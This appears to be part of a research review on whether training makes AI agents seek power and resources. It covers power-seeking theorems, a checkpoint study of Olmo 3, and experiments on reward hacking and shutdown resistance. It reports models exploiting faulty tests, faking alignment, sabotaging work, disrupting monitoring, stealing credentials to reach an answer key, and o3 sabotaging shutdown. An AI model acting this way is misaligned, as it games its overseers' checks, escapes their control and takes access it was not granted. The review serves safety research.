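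Tarsney uses a more general framework that doesn't assume a particular form of reward, but it also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Tarsney doubts the common argument that strong optimization must produce such agents. The paper concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is very different from gaining a little extra computing time.

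### Agents that do not maximize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent behave optimally. One example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and an agent that maximizes utility survives in four of them. For each assignment that makes death the best ending, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best.

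Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* if swaps like these change its choice from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that a retargetable procedure tends to favor the larger set under most assignments. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers the procedures below. The last column shows how often each would choose an option worth 0.81 over one worth 0.80.

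| Procedure | How it chooses | Chance of choosing 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | The best option, with ties broken at random | 100% |
| Minimizing | The worst option | 0% |
| Boltzmann choice | With probability proportional to e^(utility/T) | 50.2% if T = 1, 73% if T = 0.01 |
| Best of k | The best of k random draws, which may repeat | 75% if k = 2 |
| Satisficing | At random among options that reach a threshold | 50% if the threshold is 0.75 |
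| Quantilizing | At random from a top share of the options | 62.5% for the top 80% |

The result extends to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. It doesn't cover a procedure that always goes left, because swapping utilities doesn't change what that procedure does.

All the procedures in the table satisfy the theorem, yet their chance of taking a one-point gain ranges from 0% to 100%. The theorem therefore can't predict whether an agent will take such a gain. It counts the assignments under which survival is more likely than death, regardless of how much more likely. If the three endings are worth 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, in any order, a Boltzmann chooser with T = 1 survives between 66.3% and 67.0% of the time, almost entirely because two of the three endings involve survival.

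We can also conclude little from the theorem about the computing-time request itself. With or without the request, the task ends in a pass or a failure, so the request doesn't make more outcomes available. If we swap the utilities of passing and failing, an agent that preferred passing now prefers failing and has a reason not to ask for time. The agent therefore has a reason to make the request under half of the utility assignments and a reason to avoid it under the other half. The argument requires an action that makes new outcomes available, and the request only slightly raises the chance of an existing one.

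### Whether training itself is retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli also treat a whole training process as a decision procedure that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The process is retargetable if changing the reward function changes what the policy does. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent must explore many rooms to find keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms has no effect on it. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much better and is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power.

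In training, the size of a gain can matter. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a simple bandit algorithm is retargetable, but in their bandit each action always gives the same reward. Trying each action once therefore reveals a difference of any size, whereas the computing-time example needs thousands of tries.

If we reverse the reward difference in that example, the request loses a point instead of gaining one. By Lattimore's approximation for two equally likely good responses, with a learning rate of 0.1, this would lower the request's chance of taking the lead from about 52.5% to 47.5%. The training process is therefore retargetable under the definition, although its result is close to a coin toss. If the request starts out rare, a training run of ordinary length might end with few requests under either reward. Then the process would not be retargetable, just as DQN isn't in Montezuma's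 Revenge.

Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. In a footnote, they refer to Turner's argument that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a policy that pursues that reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control of AI systems, applies this caution to the power-seeking theorems in general and treats it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a serious error. Turner now thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan toward internal goals, but much less informative about policies that are optimal for a reward function.

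### When good behavior survives a change of setting

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still accept it in a slightly different one. Its result includes an explicit margin, ε, for policies that fall short of the maximum total reward. Suppose every policy within ε of the maximum shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then, in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the maximum shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as it doesn't "play dead".

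An agent plays dead when it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and an agent that used to shut down may then never do so.

Allowing for near-optimal policies is more realistic than requiring the agent to take every gain. But the guarantee applies only if avoiding shutdown would reduce reward by more than ε, so it offers no reassurance when the difference in reward is small. For example, if avoiding shutdown earns 0.01 less than shutting down and ε is 0.02, some near-optimal policies avoid shutdown, and the theorem's starting condition fails.

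Gunter and colleagues also prove a result for language models and similar systems, which they describe without a reward. They represent the inputs as points in a space and limit how fast the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change. The result helps answer whether slightly different prompts could make a model unsafe, but it does not involve gains and losses.

### A small error in the reward

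An agent can also pursue a means because the reward function mistakenly treats it as an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use an example with three states to show how badly this can turn out. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0 and has only a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches the means, where it earns −1 per step and can either stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the end, earns a large reward once, and returns to the common state.

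Suppose the end earns 20 and the agent spends an average of 98 steps in the common state. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the developer's reward function mistakenly gives +1 for the means instead of −1, a cycle earns 21 under the faulty reward, while staying at the means for 100 steps earns 100. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward therefore stays at the means forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

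The error is only 2 points, compared with 20 for reaching the end, but the agent can collect it at every step and can reach the end only about once per 100 steps. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding states are easy to revisit.

They measure the error by its *degree of conflation*, β:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

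With the numbers above, staying at the means becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 0.061. At 0.062, the agent gains only about 0.014 per step in faulty reward by staying, and loses 1.19 per step in true reward. A maximizer would switch to staying for that gain, but a policy trained on noisy rewards might not. The theorem also assumes that the agent takes the best option, however small its advantage. That assumption matters less for larger errors, because at β = 0.2 the gain from staying is about 2.7 per step, which an agent could easily detect in training.

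This kind of error can easily arise when developers learn a reward function from human judgments. People often prefer an action because of where it will lead, while standard methods assume they are judging only the reward earned so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the reward learned from enough data equals the value plus a constant. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. The ladder led toward a key, and the learned reward was high at the top.

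A small true gain works differently because extra computing time helps only if it leads to more passes. A hundred requests are worth no more than the additional passes they produce. But if the scorer gave 0.02 for every request, because careful programmers often ask for time, an agent could earn 2 points from a hundred requests without writing a working program. That is twice the reward for passing, and training would have a large and certain reward to reinforce. The result by Marklund and colleagues therefore explains how a small mistake in the reward can create a large incentive, but it doesn't show that training will find a small incentive.

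### Thorstad's objections and a possible reply

Thorstad argues that counting goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favors robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had that goal. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle the values so that they favor crime, without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, a capable system with reasonably good training might rarely acquire the goals that shuffling produces.

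Thorstad's second objection is that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. In the robot example, suppose switching off led to ten such states instead of one. With a discount factor close to 1, the robot would usually head for the state with the largest number. Under random shuffling, that state would be in Dreamland ten times out of 13, so most goals would favor entering Dreamland.

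If this conclusion is right, designers could solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. But it may be wrong because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to behavior, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower humanity. This objection matters less for small advantages, since an agent can reserve a little extra computing power without wanting to disempower anyone. In the earlier *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. They therefore show at most that designers need to use some judgment in choosing rewards.

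The theorems can be defended against the objection that they treat every imaginable goal as a live possibility. Krakovna and Kramar keep only goals that fit the agent's behavior in training, and swap reward values only among states that training never reached. Turner and Tadepalli's result depends on how the training process responds to a different reward. Developers want training methods that can teach many different tasks, so the same process really could produce some of the alternative goals. CoinRun also shows that good behavior in training can leave the goal undetermined.

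This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with robbing an old lady, but it depends on how learned goals extend to new situations. Thorstad expects language models to extend them more sensibly than small game-playing agents, because language models have learned from text on nearly every subject. If so, the numbers for unfamiliar states are related to those for familiar ones, and shuffling the unfamiliar states' numbers independently exaggerates the range of likely goals.

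One reply to the Dreamland objection is to count only differences that could plausibly matter to the agent's goal, so that the ten ways of counting sheep become one state. But the same rule would apply to the states the agent could reach by carrying on, and nobody knows how to count those for a language model. The fraction n/(n + 1) is exact for the robot with three rooms, but n has no established value for a real coding agent.

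## Whether instrumental behavior grows during training

Researchers can check whether training makes instrumental behavior more common by giving the same test to copies of one model saved at different points in training. This is more direct than counting goals, which can't show whether real training has this effect. Alparslan and colleagues made this comparison with Olmo 3, whose developers have published many such saved copies.

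### Sixteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The study used the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The test was InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts about evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. In one prompt, the model manages a five-day project and must report on its progress. A team member falls sick on the first day, and the model is told that the boss may replace it if he thinks it can't finish the project.

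OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behavior in question. The *instrumental rate* is the share of answers rated at least 0.5. For each checkpoint, the last two columns count the prompts where an answer's rating rose to at least 0.5 or fell below it, compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Gained | Lost |
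|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | – | – |
| Preference tuning | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 18 | 8 |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% | 18 | 8 |
| Step 75 | 40.8% | 29.0–51.3% | 21 | 9 |
| Step 100 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7% | 20 | 11 |
| Step 125 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% | 13 | 5 |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 15 | 8 |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 22 | 6 |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 17 | 7 |
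| Step 350 | 36.8% | 26.3–47.4% | 17 | 8 |
| Step 450 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% | 15 | 7 |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 13 | 8 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 10 | 12 |
| Step 1050 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6% | 9 | 14 |
| Step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% | 6 | 12 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 3 | 13 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as a rise during preference tuning and early reinforcement learning, followed by a decline. The evidence for the early rise is weak. The first five RLVR checkpoints average 37.1%, slightly below the rate just before RLVR began. Only step 200 stands out, at 12 and 8 points above the checkpoints on either side. With intervals this wide, the highest of 13 intermediate results could easily be that far above its neighbors by chance.

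The decline is more convincing, because from step 200 on every checkpoint has a lower rate than the one before. The researchers mainly compare the final model, which gave 9 instrumental answers, with the model after supervised fine-tuning, which gave 19. But reinforcement learning started from the preference-tuned model, which gave 29, so the fall during reinforcement learning was twice as large.

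Even the smaller fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as 13 losses and 3 gains would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's p-values are inconsistent. The abstract gives 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks, while the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four come from one-sided tests, which count only a decrease as evidence. Doubling them to allow for a change in either direction gives values between 0.018 and 0.06.

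The researchers also fit a trend line that can bend at step 200, but this adds little because they put the bend at the peak they had already observed. The published coefficients imply a value of about 20 at that step, which matches neither the rate of 46% nor the average rating of 0.42.

The 32-billion-parameter version's rate fell similarly, from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of RLVR. Seventeen answers stopped being instrumental and seven became instrumental, a split that would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues tested only those two checkpoints, so nobody knows whether the larger model's rate also rose in between. Ettinger and colleagues later continued reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model and released the result as Olmo 3.1, which gained 20 points on an instruction-following test. Testing Olmo 3.1 could show whether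 the decline continues.

### The second judge and the length limit

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Alparslan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the same answers. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of answers on average, with 55% agreement at step 200 and 88% at the end of training. The researchers suggest that the final model's answers are easier to classify.

Agreement may instead have risen because Gemini classified almost no answers as instrumental. If it had classified none that way, the judges would disagree on exactly the answers GPT-4o flagged, and agreement would equal 100% minus GPT-4o's instrumental rate. The published figures match this at ten of the 16 checkpoints and differ by at most three answers at the other six. The average gap between the two judges' ratings is also within 0.02 of GPT-4o's average rating at every checkpoint, as it would be if Gemini's ratings were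 nearly all zero. Either Gemini was extremely lenient or the scoring program misread its replies. In both cases, agreement rose automatically as GPT-4o's instrumental rate fell, so the rise doesn't confirm that fall.

Another problem is that the researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches an answer. In *When are likely answers right?* (2026), the thinking versions of Qwen3 did worse on three of six datasets, mainly because they often reached the token limit without answering. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) used the same 1,024-token limit on another thinking model, but inserted text to end any reasoning still unfinished at that point and let the model write a short conclusion.

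Alparslan and colleagues don't mention such a step or report how many answers the limit cut off. If Olmo's reasoning grew longer during RLVR, more answers from later checkpoints would be cut off before they reached a plan, and the instrumental rate could fall even if the model's eventual plans would have been the same. The limit could also raise the rate, because unfinished reasoning may include discussion of deception that would have been rejected in the full answer. The researchers saved all the answers, so counting the unfinished ones would be easy, and repeating the test with a higher limit would probably settle the question.

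Prompt wording is a smaller concern. About half of the prompts use openly harmful language, but every checkpoint received the same prompts, so wording could produce a trend only if the model's sensitivity to it changed during training. The paper found no consistent change in that sensitivity.

### Written plans and small gains

Even with a perfect judge and no length limit, InstrumentalEval would provide little evidence about small instrumental advantages, because the model only writes about what it would do and never receives extra time or avoids a shutdown. Some prompts also come close to requesting the behavior. For example, a prompt about organizing a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt includes a request for steps that people might not immediately notice.

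The prompts also give the model strong reasons to misbehave, such as the threat of replacement, and many of the behaviors are harmful. A model that refused all of them would have an instrumental rate of zero, even if it took every small gain available, such as a little extra computing time on each coding task. *Instrumental Choices* measured what agents do, which is closer to the question, but it tested finished models, so it can't show how the behavior changed during training.

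The decline also fits the earlier point that reinforcement acts only on what the reward covers. Alparslan and colleagues note that checking answers to mathematics and coding problems gives a model little direct incentive to preserve itself or gather resources. They suggest that RLVR may narrow a model's behavior to the kinds of reasoning that pass the checks. If so, instrumental behavior could grow in a training environment where extra resources raise the score.

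An older result with a different kind of reward points the other way. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues used questionnaires and found that models with more training on human preferences expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Olmo's instrumental rate also rose during preference tuning, so the two results may be compatible. But both concern what models write, not how much a model would do for a small gain.

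If the decline is real, it counts against the broad prediction that reinforcement learning makes models more instrumental regardless of what it rewards. It provides little evidence about whether training would strengthen a model's tendency to make a request worth one percentage point.

### Does reward hacking spread to other misbehavior?

Training on code seldom rewards avoiding shutdown, but it can reward exploiting a faulty test. If a model that learns such exploits also becomes more willing to deceive people or take resources in other settings, reinforcement learning could increase instrumental behavior without directly rewarding it. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, cheating on puzzles carried over to cheating on tests in ordinary programming, which doesn't show that it would also spread to deceiving people or taking resources.

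In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that misbehavior spread much more widely. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, after describing possible exploits to the models in invented documents or in the prompt. Models that learned to use the exploits also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of misbehavior produces other kinds. The spread stopped when the researchers prevented the hacking, made safety training more varied, or used *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploits are acceptable.

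Outsiders can't rerun this study because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built a public version at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on competitive programming problems with three known exploits. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In others, the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the exploits.

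All four models learned to hack in most of the runs with hints in the prompt. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. These are the misbehavior rates for some of the runs that learned:

| Model and source of hints | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
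| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

One test accounts for most of the higher averages. In the first 7-billion-parameter run with documents, framing a colleague contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same problems with the exploits disabled. The 32-billion-parameter models clearly misbehaved more than their control, but the comparison was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter run because its control had also drifted toward misbehavior.

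The documents may explain part of the effect. They significantly raised the average score of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in Anthropic's study. Of the listed behaviors, disrupting monitoring most resembles a classic instrumental means, and its rate ranged from 1% to 18% with no obvious pattern.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments, many of which required different exploits. The models received no documents or hints and found the exploits themselves. Both came to hack frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. On the six tests from Anthropic's study, however, their rates of misaligned behavior stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training.

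One of the new test environments closely resembles the computing-time example. The task was to speed up a parallel computation, which an agent could do by acquiring more processors than it should have had. The model increasingly exploited this environment as it trained on others. But it mostly did so by computing answers in advance and reusing them during the timed run, so the result is stronger evidence of growing exploitation in general than of a growing tendency to acquire processors.

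The models also missed opportunities for large rewards. In a maze task, the scoring function was in the file system and was easy to exploit. The models rarely looked for it, although they exploited the flaw the few times they found it. In other tasks, they tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Models that search this little would probably miss small advantages too. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, but not a strong general drive for reward. They add that a slight penalty for long responses might have discouraged exploration.

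### Why the studies disagree

Several differences in setup could explain why hacking spread in some studies and stayed contained in others. Documents about reward hacking might lead a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character, so reinforcing the trait strengthens the character too, while a model that discovers exploits one at a time may learn only the exploits. However, Anthropic and AISI both saw some spread in runs without such documents, although a prompt that describes the exploits may have a similar effect.

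The variety of exploits might also matter. A model trained with only three exploits that always work might learn to be a cheater in general, while one trained with dozens of partial exploits might learn separate techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and that Anthropic's environments were probably no less varied than theirs. They also can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have produced more misbehavior. The choice of models is probably not the main reason, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples.

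Published results may overstate how often hacking spreads into broader misalignment. According to a commenter on the post, several private, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning failed. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes OpenAI researchers who found no misaligned character in one of their own training runs, but that run is weak evidence about whether hacking spreads because the model rarely hacked successfully during training.

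A larger experiment at Anthropic suggests that exploitative behavior learned in training may spread in some ways but not others. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint they started from never launched unauthorized attacks. But the trained model seemed aligned in tests that had no obvious grader, and the team found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current episode.

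Stealing credentials to reach an answer key is instrumental behavior, because the credentials are useful only for getting a higher score. The behavioral selection model predicts a similar pattern for a system that seeks reward on the episode and ignores later advantages. The pattern is also consistent with the contrastive-belief test, in which a late checkpoint of o3 changed its behavior to match what it believed the grader wanted. But an answer key can turn a failed task into a perfect one, so even the credential-theft experiment measured only what the model would do for a large gain.

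*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used four small test environments instead of realistic coding tasks. A model could earn extra reward by behaving safely only in test-like situations, copying text to satisfy an automatic metric, changing its own score field, or exaggerating its confidence. Models often learned these exploits, and some carried over to other environments in "structured but limited ways". In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement were harder to remove than those learned by imitating another model. In some cases, scores on the intended task stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the exploit.

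This matters for small advantages because a habit of requesting resources would be at least as hard to notice. If a request raises the pass rate by one point, the gain looks like a slight improvement in ability.

### Resistance to shutdown

The best-known tests of instrumental behavior concern shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown so they could finish. O3 sometimes did this even when told to allow the shutdown.

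In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue that the models didn't know which instruction came first. They repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, 1,000 times for each version:

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
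| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

This definition is strict, so the 16% of failures in the second version include cases where the model only looked at the files first, as well as attempts to disable the shutdown. With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time too.

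In Palisade's follow-up, clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. Both teams attribute the resistance largely to the models' efforts to finish the task, so they disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models could still have a mild preference for self-preservation, but think this test is too noisy to reveal it.

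The discussion under the post was mainly about what instrumental convergence means. One commenter argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning exactly as the theory predicts, and that the clearer instruction merely outweighs this reasoning. In reply, one of the researchers distinguished *narrow* instrumental convergence, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task, from a *general* tendency to preserve itself that reinforcement learning might produce. He thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results.

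The narrow kind would also be enough for an agent to exploit small advantages. It could request extra computing time without any survival drive if it worked out that the time would help its program pass. The shutdown tests show that models can make this kind of inference and act on it when the gain is large. In those tests, a shutdown before the model finished answering would have made it fail the whole task.

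All the models complied when the shutdown came after the task, when avoiding it would not have helped them complete the task. The experiment therefore covers cases where avoiding shutdown let a model finish the task and cases where it didn't help at all, but none where it helped only partly. It also tested only models that had finished training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made them more or less likely to resist.

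### An experiment nobody has reported

Existing studies don't vary the size of an instrumental gain from large to tiny while keeping everything else the same. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* comes closest for finished models. The researchers built 11 test environments and switched 12 factors on and off at random in more than 600,000 tests of 23 models. Models took unapproved actions more often when they had a stronger incentive. For example, giving a model an explicit goal raised the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5, as did suggesting that people's aims conflicted with its own.

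About half of the changes in behavior came from incentives like these, and the rest from other features of the situation, such as instructions not to misbehave. The researchers note that this split depends on which factors they chose. Each incentive was either present or absent, so the results can't show how behavior changes as the gain shrinks. The researchers also didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Among the training experiments described earlier, the one with favored words and formats did vary the gain, but only between 0.3 and 1.0.

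A direct test could use a tool that a model may call before each attempt at a task. Suppose half of the attempts pass without the tool. When the model has called it, the program that runs the environment turns a fixed share of failures into passes. Researchers can then set the payoff exactly, and the two-standard-error measure gives a rough idea of how much data each payoff needs:

| Payoff, in percentage points | Share of failures turned into passes | Calls needed | Rollouts needed if 10% include a call |
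|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 40% | 25 | 250 |
| 5 | 10% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 2% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0 | 0% | – | – |

Keeping the initial probability fixed is easy, because every version of the experiment can start from the same saved model. If that model calls the tool in 10% of attempts, every run starts at 10%, whatever the payoff. To study rarer behavior, researchers could fine-tune a second starting model to call the tool in 1% of attempts and repeat all the runs with it.

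Tool calls could become more common because they happen to accompany careful work, or through luck early in training. Only a comparison with the runs in which the tool gives no benefit would separate these effects from the tool's usefulness.

The benefit would also shrink as the model improved at the task. Once the model passed 90% of its attempts, turning 2% of failures into passes would add only 0.2 percentage points to its pass rate. Researchers could raise the share of failures converted as the pass rate rises, or use tasks at which the model can't improve, such as predicting a coin toss. The second option gives cleaner results but resembles real training less.

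Detecting the effect of small payoffs would require many runs as well as long ones. By Lattimore's approximation, if two behaviors start out equally likely and one has a one-point advantage, that one might take the lead in only 52.5% of runs at a high learning rate. Distinguishing this from a coin toss takes about 1,600 runs. At a lower learning rate, the figure is 58%, and about 160 runs are enough. *SimHack* reports 325 runs with small models, so an experiment with 160 runs is realistic.

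The prompts would need to be designed as carefully as the payoffs. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and unintended hints can produce behavior that looks meaningful but comes from the test itself. The dispute over shutdown is a good example of this problem. The prompt should therefore describe the tool without recommending or forbidding it.

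After training, the researchers could offer each model an unfamiliar resource, such as priority in a queue, and tell it how much the resource would raise its chance of success. A model with a narrow habit would mostly ignore the offer. One with a general drive for resources would accept it even if the gain were zero, and an explicit maximizer would accept a one-point gain unless it came with a larger penalty. If models trained only with the 50-point tool accepted the one-point offer but declined it when it came with a two-point penalty, that would show that training on large gains had taught them to take small ones.
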